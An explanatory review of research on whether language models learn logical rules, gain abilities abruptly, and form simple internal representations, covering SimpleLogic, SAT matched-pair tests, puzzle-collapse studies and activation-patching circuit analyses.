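# Evidence that language models learn logic, gain abilities abruptly, and form simple internal representations

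## The three claims and the kinds of evidence for them

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Its developers choose the network's design and give it a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions. They do not write rules of grammar, arithmetic or logic into the network. Later training on conversations and on problems with checkable answers shapes the model further, but this debate is mostly about what a network can learn from prediction.

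Three claims recur in that debate: that language models learn rules of logic from text, that some of their abilities appear abruptly as the models grow, and that training drives networks toward simple descriptions of their data. Each claim has a weak form about what the model does and a strong form about what goes on inside it. People often cite evidence for the weak form as if it proved the strong one.

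### Prediction, loss and the Transformer

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The loss is the average of minus the log-probability that the model gave to the actual token:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

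With logarithms to base 2, the sum is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, one with probability 1/8 adds three, and one with probability 0.99 adds about 0.015. The training algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average loss on new text cannot fall to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *Know Your Limits* (2025) describes the minimum possible loss as the entropy of language, the uncertainty inherent in predicting any next element.

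Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In its simplest form, the algorithm minimises the loss plus $c\sum w^2$, where the sum is over all the weights $w$ and $c$ is a small constant. If two settings of the weights fit the data equally well, the penalty favours the one with smaller weights. This can help explain why a network settles on one solution and not another.

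Average loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, data or computation, and a scaling law is a formula that describes this decrease. A typical scaling law for model size is $L(N) = E + A/N^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is the average loss, $N$ is the number of weights, and $E$ is the value the loss approaches as $N$ grows. Researchers estimate $A$ and $\alpha$ from smaller models.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, that every layer updates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the updates as a running sum: each layer adds to the vector the output of its attention heads and the output of a small network that works on each token separately. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to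 the current one. It scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into proportions, and adds the tokens' information in those proportions. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

### A weak and a strong form of each claim

Inferring "B is true" from "A is true" and "if A then B" is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, whatever A and B stand for. The weak form of the claim about logic is that models solve problems like this one, including problems absent from their training text. The strong form is that they apply the rule regardless of content. A model that does this treats "if it rains, the street gets wet" exactly as it treats "if the blick daxes, the wug feps". It also accepts that "whales have gills" follows from "whales are fish"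 and "if whales are fish, whales have gills", even though the conclusion is false.

A model could also get the right answer by simpler methods. It could solve the rain problem through familiarity, since wet streets follow rain in a great many sentences, and the nonsense problem by copying whatever stands after "then". Copying gives the wrong answer when the other premise is "A is false", because nothing then follows about B, and a model that has the rule should answer accordingly.

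The claim about abruptness concerns emergent abilities. Researchers define emergence in different ways, but they usually mean an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The weak form of the claim is only that a score jumps, while the strong form is that the model itself changes abruptly, for instance because a new mechanism forms within a short stretch of training. A score can jump while the model improves steadily if the test gives no credit for near misses. Barez and colleagues point out that an internal mechanism may also develop gradually and then show up in behaviour all at once. A jump across model sizes does not imply a jump across training steps, or the reverse, because a curve across model sizes compares separately trained networks, while a curve across training steps follows a single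 network.

For the claim about simple descriptions, Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use a standard formula from information theory. The description length of some data $D$, using a model $M$, is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known, and it shrinks as the model's predictions improve. The weak claim is that the second term is small, which is usually what people mean when they say that a language model compresses its data. The strong claim is that the model's internal mechanism is also simple enough to have a short description. A network with seven billion 16-bit weights takes 14 gigabytes to write out in full, so if it is simple, the simplicity must lie in the function it computes or in how it organises its activations.

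### What each kind of evidence can establish

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's behaviour on controlled problems. An experimenter can write several hundred problems of the form "A; if A then B", change the content while keeping the form fixed, and include some problems with false premises. If accuracy drops when nonsense words replace familiar ones, the model was not applying the rule regardless of content, at least not under that wording. Another wording might still bring the ability out, so behavioural tests are much better at confirming that a capability is present than that it is absent. Success is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues stress that two models may compute identical answers in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. Leaked test questions can also inflate the score, even if the training text contains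 only one copy of the benchmark.

One kind of internal evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from the model's activations. To look for the premise "A is true", a researcher records the activations at one layer for many prompts, half of which affirm A and half of which deny it, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the information is present at that layer. A powerful probe may succeed by computing the answer itself, so careful researchers also train one on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. Even with this control, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the information may not affect any later layer.

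Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on "A is false; if A then B", saves an activation, and copies it into a run on "A is true; if A then B" at the same layer and token, then lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. If the model stops concluding B, the copied activation carried something that the model's answer depends on.

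Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, ran this kind of experiment on a similar rule, which was to output "dog" if the number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. Under this rule, the truth of the condition and the answer word change together, so a patch that flips the answer could be carrying either. They therefore added prompts with the rule reversed, so that a number above 5 calls for "cat". In the middle layers, patching in an activation from a run where the condition was false flipped the answer almost every time, but patching in one from a reversed-rule run, where the condition was still true and only the answer word differed, almost never did. Those layers therefore carried the truth of the condition. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the three models tested, this pattern held through layer 22 and inverted at layer 23, and from there on the patches carried the answer word. Across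 the three models and six languages, the result met a criterion set in advance in 17 of 18 combinations.

In the other half of their study, they searched for a part of the activations that links the condition to the right answer. The part they found swapped "dog" and "cat" perfectly but had no effect on a new pair of words. If they had not tested the new pair, they would have reported a general mechanism for routing answers that their data do not support.

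The effect of patching also depends on the layer. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports swapping the "then" part of sentences of the form "if x, then z". In GPT-2, an early and small language model, the answer tended to change to match the swap in early layers but seldom did in later ones. The researchers had expected the model to collect information early and apply the rule late. Others have tested many components in this way to find circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuits found are seldom complete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

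Mathematical results, by contrast, cover whole classes of networks at once. Some concern what a network can compute. A single unit can perform the example inference. Let one input be 1 if the text affirms A and another be 1 if it contains "if A then B", and let the unit switch on when their sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both premises are present. Other designs cannot compute certain functions, and Minsky and Papert's 1969 work on such limits contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. Training may not find a rule that a network can represent, so a second group of results concerns which of the many functions that fit the data training tends to find. A third group relates one task to another. For example, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good next-token predictors are, in one sense, equivalent to good compressors of a certain type.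 Results like these apply to a real model only if it meets their assumptions, and whether it does is usually an open question.

### The argument that joins the claims

The idea that prediction leads to understanding is older than current models. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), Mahoney proposed in 1999 that accurate prediction of the next character should be the test for AI, because better prediction requires understanding the text. He also noted that the task is equivalent to compression. The Hutter Prize, which *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) places in the same tradition, made compressing Wikipedia text its objective in 2006. The best-known recent advocate of the idea is Ilya Sutskever, a leading architect of today's models. Queloz and Beckmann relate his example of a detective story, where a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies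 and motives in the plot to predict the culprit's name accurately.

In 2023, Kenneth Li of Harvard and his colleagues trained a small language model on millions of games of Othello, each written as a plain sequence of moves. According to Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, a probe recovered the state of the board from the model's activations, and when the researchers altered the activations to turn a black piece white, the model changed its moves to match. Li's explanation was that finding the rule behind the games "is the best way to compress" them.

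Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it, since a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode.
2. Much of the text came from people and processes that follow rules, among them rules of inference.
3. The shortest description of enough such text therefore uses those rules.
4. Training pushes the network toward short descriptions, so it should find the rules.
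5. A rule may be of little use until all its parts are in place, so the network may acquire it suddenly.

The example inference shows why a rule could save more bits than it takes to state. Suppose a model without the rule gives each conclusion B a probability of 1/8, so that encoding B takes three bits, and a model with the rule gives it 0.99. Over a million such arguments, the rule saves nearly three million bits and needs stating only once. Over ten arguments, it saves about 30 bits, which may be fewer than it takes to state the rule.

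Several of these steps could fail. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which follows Rae's version of the argument, explicitly assumes that one consistent mechanism generated all the data. Under that assumption, better compression brings a model closer to the mechanism. Text from the internet may not satisfy this assumption, because it contains fallacies, fiction and statements by people who contradict each other.

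Good compression may also rest on the wrong regularities. Queloz and Beckmann contrast Kepler, who reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws, with an imagined stenographer who rewrites the records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but only Kepler's method predicts where Venus will be. A language model might likewise exploit patterns in how people word arguments instead of the rules that make the arguments valid. A mistake that everyone makes in the same way is also a regularity, so learning it can save bits too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines this by measuring how much better an ordinary file compressor does on correct answers than on incorrect ones, and comparing that difference with how strongly models prefer the correct answers. The two tended to rise together over nine conditions, although in four of them the use of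 several different wrong rules inflated the measured preference.

Training may not produce the network that compresses the data best. The loss tracks $L(D \mid M)$ but does not penalise $L(M)$. Weight decay does add a penalty, but a network with small weights need not have a short description. Queloz and Beckmann themselves expect a system trained only for predictive accuracy to drift toward what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complex to interpret. Training could also stall at a good enough solution, or the network's architecture could rule out the right one. Any rule the network finds may cover only the sort of content that occurs in the text, with no pressure to extend it to blicks and wugs.

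The claim that abilities appear suddenly is the weakest part of the argument. Compression doesn't require sudden learning, because if half a rule saves half the bits, the network can learn the rule gradually. And even if the network learns each rule suddenly, learning them at different times can still make the average loss fall smoothly.

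## Logic problems as a test of rule learning

In 2020, Peter Clark and two colleagues trained Transformers on logic problems written in simple English. The models scored nearly perfectly, which encouraged the claim that such networks can learn to reason. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested that claim more rigorously, using BERT, an early Transformer language model from Google, and a family of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about Alice, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "if smart and careful, patient", and then asks whether another adjective applies to her. The adjectives come from a fixed list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answers. A problem has at most 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and no answer takes more than six steps of inference.

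### What BERT learned from SimpleLogic

A short procedure called forward chaining solves every SimpleLogic problem. It starts with a list of the known facts. Each pass adds the conclusions of all rules whose conditions are on the list, and the procedure stops when a pass adds nothing new. The answer is "true" if the adjective in question is on the final list. Suppose Alice is smart and careful, and the rules are "if smart, calm", "if calm and careful, patient" and "if patient and rich, famous". The first pass adds "calm" and the second adds "patient". The third adds nothing, because "rich" is not on the list, so "Alice is famous" is false.

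BERT can run this procedure. Zhang and colleagues proved this by setting the weights of a standard-sized BERT by hand. Its first layer parses the text, each later layer carries out one pass, and the last also looks up the answer. A network built this way with $n$ layers can solve problems of up to $n-2$ steps, and theirs solved every problem of up to ten steps. If a trained BERT fails on six-step problems, the network had the capacity to solve them but training did not find the right weights.

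They used two methods to sample problems for training BERT. Drawing evenly from all possible problems would be no use, since over 99.99 percent of them have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules. In rule-priority sampling, they first drew the number of adjectives, facts and rules, then filled in the facts and rules at random, and finally worked out the answer by forward chaining. In label-priority sampling, they first decided at random which adjectives would be true, then drew facts and rules that agreed with that decision. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and forward chaining always gives the right answer. They drew 560,000 problems by each method and trained a separate BERT on each set.

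| Training problems | Test problems | Accuracy at 1 step | At 3 steps | At 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

At six steps, the BERT trained on rule-priority problems got 95.5 percent of rule-priority problems right but only 57.3 percent of label-priority problems, where guessing would get 50 percent. Its high score on rule-priority problems suggests that it hadn't simply learned forward chaining and lost its place after four or five steps. That explanation fits the BERT trained on label-priority problems even less well, because it got only 66.9 percent of single-step rule-priority problems right. Training on both kinds at once didn't fix the problem. The resulting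 model reached 95.6 percent at six steps on a mixed test, but only 55.2 percent after Zhang and colleagues changed label-priority sampling so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs.

They attribute this to statistical cues that BERT had learned, the most obvious being the number of rules. An extra rule can make new conclusions provable but can never undo a proof, so the answer is more often "true" in problems with more rules. In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7 percent of those with 80. The exact relationship differs between the two sampling methods, so a model that relies on it will do well on one sample and badly on the other.

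To check that BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues built a sample in which half the answers were true at every number of rules up to 80. A BERT trained on ordinary rule-priority problems scored 88.3 percent on the balanced problems at six steps, down from 95.5. Another BERT, trained on the balanced problems, scored 68.1 percent on label-priority problems at that depth, about 11 points better than the original but still far below what forward chaining would achieve.

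Removing all such cues isn't practical. The number of facts also predicts the answer, as does the average length of the rules, since a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. The cues become stronger in combination, which makes them expensive to remove. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature are true, and $p$ is above one half, balancing them means throwing away true ones. To end up with as many problems as before, a researcher must start with about

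$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8 percent are true, and the factor is about 5.5. For those that also have an average rule length in a certain narrow range, the share is 97.5 percent and the factor is 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises them to 99.1 percent and almost 56. This is the cost for one combination of three cues that the researchers happened to think of, and a network may use others that nobody has thought of.

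### Satisfiability and matched pairs

BERT is tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about what larger models learn. But cues also affect tests of larger models, because any random sample of logic problems is likely to contain them. Researchers have since looked for tests in which the cues don't help, several of which use Boolean satisfiability.

In a satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. In 3-SAT, each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or not-y or z". Recognising that a formula is unsatisfiable amounts to recognising that one statement follows from others. For example, "if A then B" means the same as "not-A or B", so "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B" exactly because the clauses "A", "not-A or B" and "not-B" cannot all hold.

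In random formulas, the number of clauses per variable is a cue to the answer, much like the number of rules in SimpleLogic. Each added clause rules out some settings of the variables, so formulas with many clauses per variable tend to be unsatisfiable. Large random 3-SAT formulas change sharply from nearly always satisfiable to nearly always unsatisfiable at about 4.26 clauses per variable. A model that always answers "satisfiable" will therefore be right nearly every time at 3.5 clauses per variable and wrong nearly every time at 5. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on formulas with 75 variables and found that most were heavily biased toward "satisfiable" whatever the ratio. Only GPT-5 gave that answer steadily less often as the ratio rose, and its decline came at a higher ratio and was more gradual than the actual drop in the share of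 satisfiable formulas.

They then built matched pairs by making one small edit to an unsatisfiable formula. The edit added or removed a "not", replaced one variable with another, or deleted a clause. A conventional solver confirmed that the edited formula was satisfiable. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. The model that always answers "satisfiable" still gets 50 percent of the formulas right, one from each pair, but scores 0 on pairs. A model can't rely on the number of clauses either, because the two formulas differ by at most one clause.

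The baseline for a pair score is 25 percent, the share of pairs that random guessing would get right on average. If a model is right on a share $s$ of the satisfiable formulas and a share $u$ of the unsatisfiable ones, and its successes on the two are independent, it gets $s \times u$ of the pairs right. With random guessing, both shares are one half. A model that scores below 25 percent probably favors one of the answers.

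On the smallest 3-SAT formulas, pair scores were close to 100 percent. At 25 variables, GPT-5 still got 79 percent of the pairs right. The other models got about 50 percent of single formulas right at that size, and many got fewer than 20 percent of the pairs, which is worse than tossing a coin. In an extra run at 50 variables, GPT-5 got 35 percent, but only about a fifth of its attempts finished before the time limit, so this result is little guide to how it would do on the formulas it did not finish.

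The models did better on 2-SAT, where clauses have two variables and a fast solution method exists. GPT-5's pair score stayed high up to 50 variables, the largest size tested, but Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair beyond 10 variables. All these results come from a paper published in July 2026, when GPT-5 was almost a year old.

### Asking for a working solution

Even on matched pairs, a model can correctly answer "satisfiable" without having found a setting that works. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, therefore asked for the setting as well and checked it with a program. They used 2-SAT, in which each clause amounts to two if-then rules. "x or y" means that if x is false then y is true, and if y is false then x is true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable x, one chain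 of these rules leads from x to not-x and another leads back. Solving 2-SAT therefore involves following rules, much as in SimpleLogic.

They tested seven publicly available models of 14 to 120 billion weights, with 60 prompts for each type and size of formula. The table gives results from February 2026 for four of the models. The unsatisfiable formulas contain a cycle of contradictory rules. The satisfiable ones consist of two groups of clauses linked by a single clause. One group favours setting variables to true, and the other favours setting them to false.

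| Model | Unsatisfiable, 10 clauses: correct | Unsatisfiable, 100 clauses: correct | Satisfiable, 100 clauses: correct | Satisfiable, 100 clauses: working setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.7% | 20.0% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 75.0% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 98.3% | 76.7% | 91.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.0% | 40.0% | 100.0% | 53.3% |

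Llama comes close to the imaginary model that always answers "satisfiable". It gave this answer for 88.3 percent of all the unsatisfiable formulas, and although it scored perfectly on the satisfiable ones, it hardly ever gave a setting that worked. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shows a smaller gap between correct answers and working settings here, but a very large one on another type of formula, in which most variables must copy or reverse the value of a few others. It correctly called all the 50-clause formulas of this type satisfiable but found a working setting for only 8.3 percent of them. The zeros for Phi-4-reasoning-plus are harder to interpret because the model often exceeded the maximum output length, and Es-sebbani and colleagues counted incomplete answers as wrong.

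They also changed how the formulas were presented without changing the logic. Accuracy was similar whether a fixed template turned the clauses into statements about team members, party guests or locked doors. But it fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as a paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. Clause order affected accuracy on every type of formula, and irrelevant extra clauses lowered it on satisfiable ones. None of these changes would affect a program that follows the rules. A language model must first extract the clauses from the text, though, so part of the loss may come from misreading the story. The order effects are stronger evidence that the models don't simply follow the rules. Shuffling the clauses unexpectedly helped on the formulas with copied variables, perhaps because it broke up groups of neighbouring clauses that had misled the models.

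### The collapse as problems grow

In all of these tests, accuracy falls as the problems get larger. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, claim that the fall is abrupt, and compare it to ice melting. They gave each problem a complexity score, the square root of a weighted count of its logical operators and inference steps. As the score rose, accuracy held steady over some ranges and dropped sharply in one or two others, until it reached about one third, the level of random guessing. Asking a model to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy, but the drop still began at the same score.

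They call this a fundamental property of current models, which goes well beyond their evidence. They tested open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the two smallest versions of GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025 or earlier. Their complexity score correlates with accuracy at only about −0.4, where −1 would be a perfect fit, so it misses much of what makes a problem hard for these models. The larger Gemma models also did better than the smaller ones at every level of complexity, instead of performing equally well on easy problems and collapsing at a higher level.

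The best-known report of a collapse is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). It tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long workings before they answer, on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. According to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), the Apple researchers found that accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, and that the models often reasoned less at that point despite having plenty of room to continue. Utsho and colleagues ran a similar study on nine kinds of puzzle, with models including GPT-5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They too report rapid and often abrupt declines, many larger than 50 percent, and found that longer reasoning did not reliably help.

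Part of the dispute over such results is about answer length. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at five tokens a move, listing them takes about 164,000 tokens. Kimi K2, one of the models that Utsho and colleagues tested, can handle 128,000 tokens at once, so it could have learned the procedure perfectly and still be unable to write out the answer. This objection does not apply to puzzles whose solutions fit easily, and it does not readily explain why models would write less while they still have room.

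Another objection is that some puzzles in a test may have no solution. For example, nobody can measure out 5 litres with jugs of 4 and 6 litres, because every reachable amount is even. If the checking program accepts only a working solution, a model that correctly replies "impossible" gets the same zero as one that writes nonsense. This problem is worst when the change that makes a puzzle harder also makes it less likely to be solvable, as adding clauses does in random 3-SAT. Es-sebbani and colleagues avoided it by constructing their satisfiable formulas around a known solution. The matched pairs avoid it because "unsatisfiable" is the right answer for half of the formulas.

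### Telling slips from cues

Suppose that a collapse is real, and that neither output limits nor impossible puzzles explain it. Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching, on the grounds that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually. But a formula in their own paper implies that it need not. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of solving a puzzle that takes $L$ steps is

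$$P(\text{success}) \approx p^{L}$$

A model that follows the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly with probability $p = 0.999$ would solve the 7-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, 88 percent of the time. It would succeed 36 percent of the time with 10 disks and less than 2 percent with 12. A plot of its success rate against the number of disks would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model follows the same procedure with the same error rate throughout.

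To distinguish a model that applies a rule imperfectly from one that relies on a statistical cue, one has to look at where the errors fall. If the model is applying a rule, errors should become more frequent as the number of steps increases, but should not depend on how the researcher sampled the problems. In the simplest case, the error rate per step is constant, and the logarithm of the success rate falls linearly with the number of steps. BERT fails the sampling part of this test on SimpleLogic, because its accuracy at a given number of steps depended heavily on the sampling method. The plateaus in *Logical Phase Transitions* do not fit a constant error rate per step either, although the complexity score combines steps with operators, which makes it a poor way to check.

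Another test is to have a model attempt the same problem repeatedly. Random slips vary between attempts, so if they cause the errors, the model's most common answer should be better than a typical single attempt. A model that relies on a cue will tend to repeat the same mistake. Researchers can also correct the first wrong step in a model's working and let it continue. If it was following a rule, it should do about as well on the remaining steps as on a new problem of that length.

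GPT-5's 79 percent on matched pairs at 25 variables is hard to attribute to a cue in the wording or the clause count, because both formulas in a pair are almost identical. But in the same paper, GPT-5 did much worse when the researchers converted the formulas into vertex-cover problems, which ask whether a given number of nodes in a network is enough to touch every link. The conversion preserves the answer, yet GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables dropped to about 27 percent, roughly what random guessing would give. GPT-5 may have learned something specific to formulas. The drop could also be an effect of length, because the textbook conversion turns a formula of 25 variables and 90 clauses into a network of 320 nodes, which gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. A vertex-cover test with smaller networks would help to separate these two explanations.

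### Learning rules from examples, in people and models

People are a useful comparison because they can learn rules and still make plenty of errors. For instance, they tend to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared people with models on a task from a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, in which participants had to infer an unstated rule. They saw small sets of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and had to work out which objects counted as "wudsy" or another made-up word. After each set they learned the correct answers. Of the 112 rules, 34 combined an object's own features, as in "circle or blue", and 78 also depended on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object". About 22 people attempted each rule, and the models received the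 same sets as text.

On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labelled 98.7 percent correctly under the simpler rules, compared with 93.2 percent for people. Under the rules that involve other objects, GPT-4 scored 73.7 percent and people scored 79.2 percent. Gemma-7B, a much smaller open model, came closer to people's score, with 78.4 percent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores reflect what was possible then.

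GPT-4's result on the simpler rules is less impressive than it looks. With three sizes, three colours and three shapes, there are only 27 kinds of object, and participants saw about 75 objects per rule. If all kinds came up equally often, someone who memorized each kind's label and guessed on unseen kinds would get about 95 percent right in the last quarter. Memorizing helps much less when the label depends on the other objects, and those were the rules on which GPT-4 fell behind people. The far weaker GPT-2 got 70.9 percent right on a shorter run in which people averaged 75.3, so even these labels are partly predictable without the rule.

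Loo and colleagues also had GPT-4 state the rule it had inferred before it labelled each new set. Its final statement fitted all the labels for 15 of the 34 simpler rules and none of the 78 others. It did worst when an object had to have exactly one of two features. For "circle or blue, but not both", it proposed large green circles and medium yellow circles, which fitted 71 percent of the labels. It generally listed features of the objects that had fitted the rule so far. A program that searches for formulas built from given logical operators did much better, fitting all the labels for 28 of the 34 simpler rules and about 23 percent of the others.

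GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules about 96 percent of the time. It may have stated the rule it had learned, or it may only have followed what it had just written. We don't know whether people would state the rules any better. Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants for descriptions but did not analyse them. The descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules the participants seemed to be applying.

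## How models carry out logical inference internally

Several groups have studied the internal computation that language models use to answer logic problems. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) traced how four models process short problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", layer by layer. A typical problem reads "A is True, B is False, C = (not-A or not-B). C is". The next word should be "True", because B is false and so not-B is true. Each problem is paired with another that has the opposite answer and nearly always differs in a single fact. Here the paired problem has "B is True", which makes C false.

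### One problem, layer by layer

The problems cover 11 rules of Boolean algebra. The example uses De Morgan's rule, under which "not-A or not-B" means the same as "not both A and B". Under another rule, "A and not-A" is always false. Slightly more than half of the 20,000 pairs take two steps, because the model must first work out an intermediate variable. Chen and colleagues wrote every problem in two orders, with either the facts or the expression first, and had the models answer without writing out any reasoning.

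| Model | Facts first: accuracy | Facts first: both twins correct | Expression first: accuracy | Expression first: both twins correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

The two orders are logically equivalent, but both Qwen3 models scored about 13 points lower when the expression came first. On two-step problems, Qwen3-14B dropped from 82.7 to 61.7 percent.

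For the internal analysis, the researchers kept only the pairs that a model got right in both versions. One of their main methods was to patch activations from the run with "B is False" into the run with "B is True" and measure how far the answer moved from "False" back toward "True". If a model answers "True" to both versions, there is no "False" answer for the patch to change. But the restriction removes at least 60 percent of the pairs for Llama and Mistral, and with them any evidence about how these models fail. The models may also have guessed some of the remaining pairs correctly, since random answers get a quarter of all pairs right. If Llama solved some facts-first pairs and guessed on the rest, the 38.4 percent it got right would consist of about 18 percent solved and just over 20 percent guessed correctly.

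Chen and colleagues tested when a model uses each part of the prompt by replacing the output at that part's tokens with an average over the whole prompt, one layer at a time. Erasing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, the expression in the middle layers, and the question in the late layers. These ranges overlap, but their order was the same in all four models, even when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. The question's late role is partly a result of the Transformer's design, because the answer comes from the last token and late computation at any other token can't affect it unless a still later layer copies the result across. The models' use of the facts before the expression is more informative, since it doesn't depend on the order of the text.

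Patching single tokens located the influence more precisely. When the facts came first, nearly all of it was at the word "False" in the early layers, at the end of the expression in the middle layers, and at the final "is" in the late layers. These are boundary tokens, which end a fact, an expression or a question. A token's vector can depend only on the text up to that token, so the whole expression is first available at its end. When the expression came first, patching its last token had no effect, because that token precedes the facts and its activations are therefore identical in both twins.

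The facts keep some influence after this. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, the effect of patching the word "False" fell while the effect of patching a mention of the variable rose. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model looking up B's value to use in the expression. The lookup was clearest in Qwen3-14B on two-step problems with the expression first. It was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral, although Chen and colleagues call it universal in their discussion. The clearest case is puzzling because a "B" in an expression placed before the facts cannot hold B's value, so the lookup must happen at some other mention of the variable.

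In the late layers, patching the word "False" still affected the answer, especially on two-step problems. Across groups of problems with the same rule and number of steps, this late effect correlated with difficulty at about 0.45. The researchers suggest that the model retains the facts when it can't pass forward everything it needs at once. Alternatively, the model may not have finished processing the facts in hard problems when the last layers begin.

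They sorted the most influential attention heads into three types. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between clauses. Transmission heads, in the middle layers, gather information within a clause toward its last token. Fact-retrieval heads, from the middle layers on, link the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False". To test the heads' importance, the researchers replaced the outputs of 32 at a time with averages and measured the change in the margin, meaning the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, the margin fell by 0.58 for fact-retrieval heads, 0.51 for transmission heads and 0.21 for splitting heads. It rose by 0.05 for random heads outside the three types.

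The comparison favours the selected heads because the researchers had shortlisted them for how much damage their removal caused. Their scoring method also gives every shortlisted head one of the three labels, so it would be surprising if any model lacked a type. In Mistral, removing random heads also did severe damage, and in Llama, removing any of the three types had much the same effect.

These results don't show where the model computes C's value from B's. The twins hardly ever differ in "and" or "or", so patching traces a fact through the network but doesn't show how the model applies the operator to it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the small network in each layer carries out the Boolean operations.

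### Circuits for implication and syllogisms

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) examines implication in more detail, using problems such as "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?" The models saw a few worked examples and then wrote a short proof. The proof's first word should be "A", the fact that makes C true. If the question is about E instead, the first word should be "D". The researchers studied the models just before they wrote that word, looking for attention heads whose activations switch it between "A" and "D".

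In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the researchers found four groups of attention heads that work in sequence. The first finds the rule that ends in the queried variable, and the second carries this information to the place where the answer begins. The third picks out the relevant fact, and the fourth picks out the variable to write. The researchers let 13 of these heads run normally and froze all other heads at their activations from the question about E. The model kept 94 percent of its usual preference for "A" over "D". When they also froze the rule-finding heads, the preference reversed almost completely. When they froze the fact-processing heads instead, 17 percent of the preference remained.

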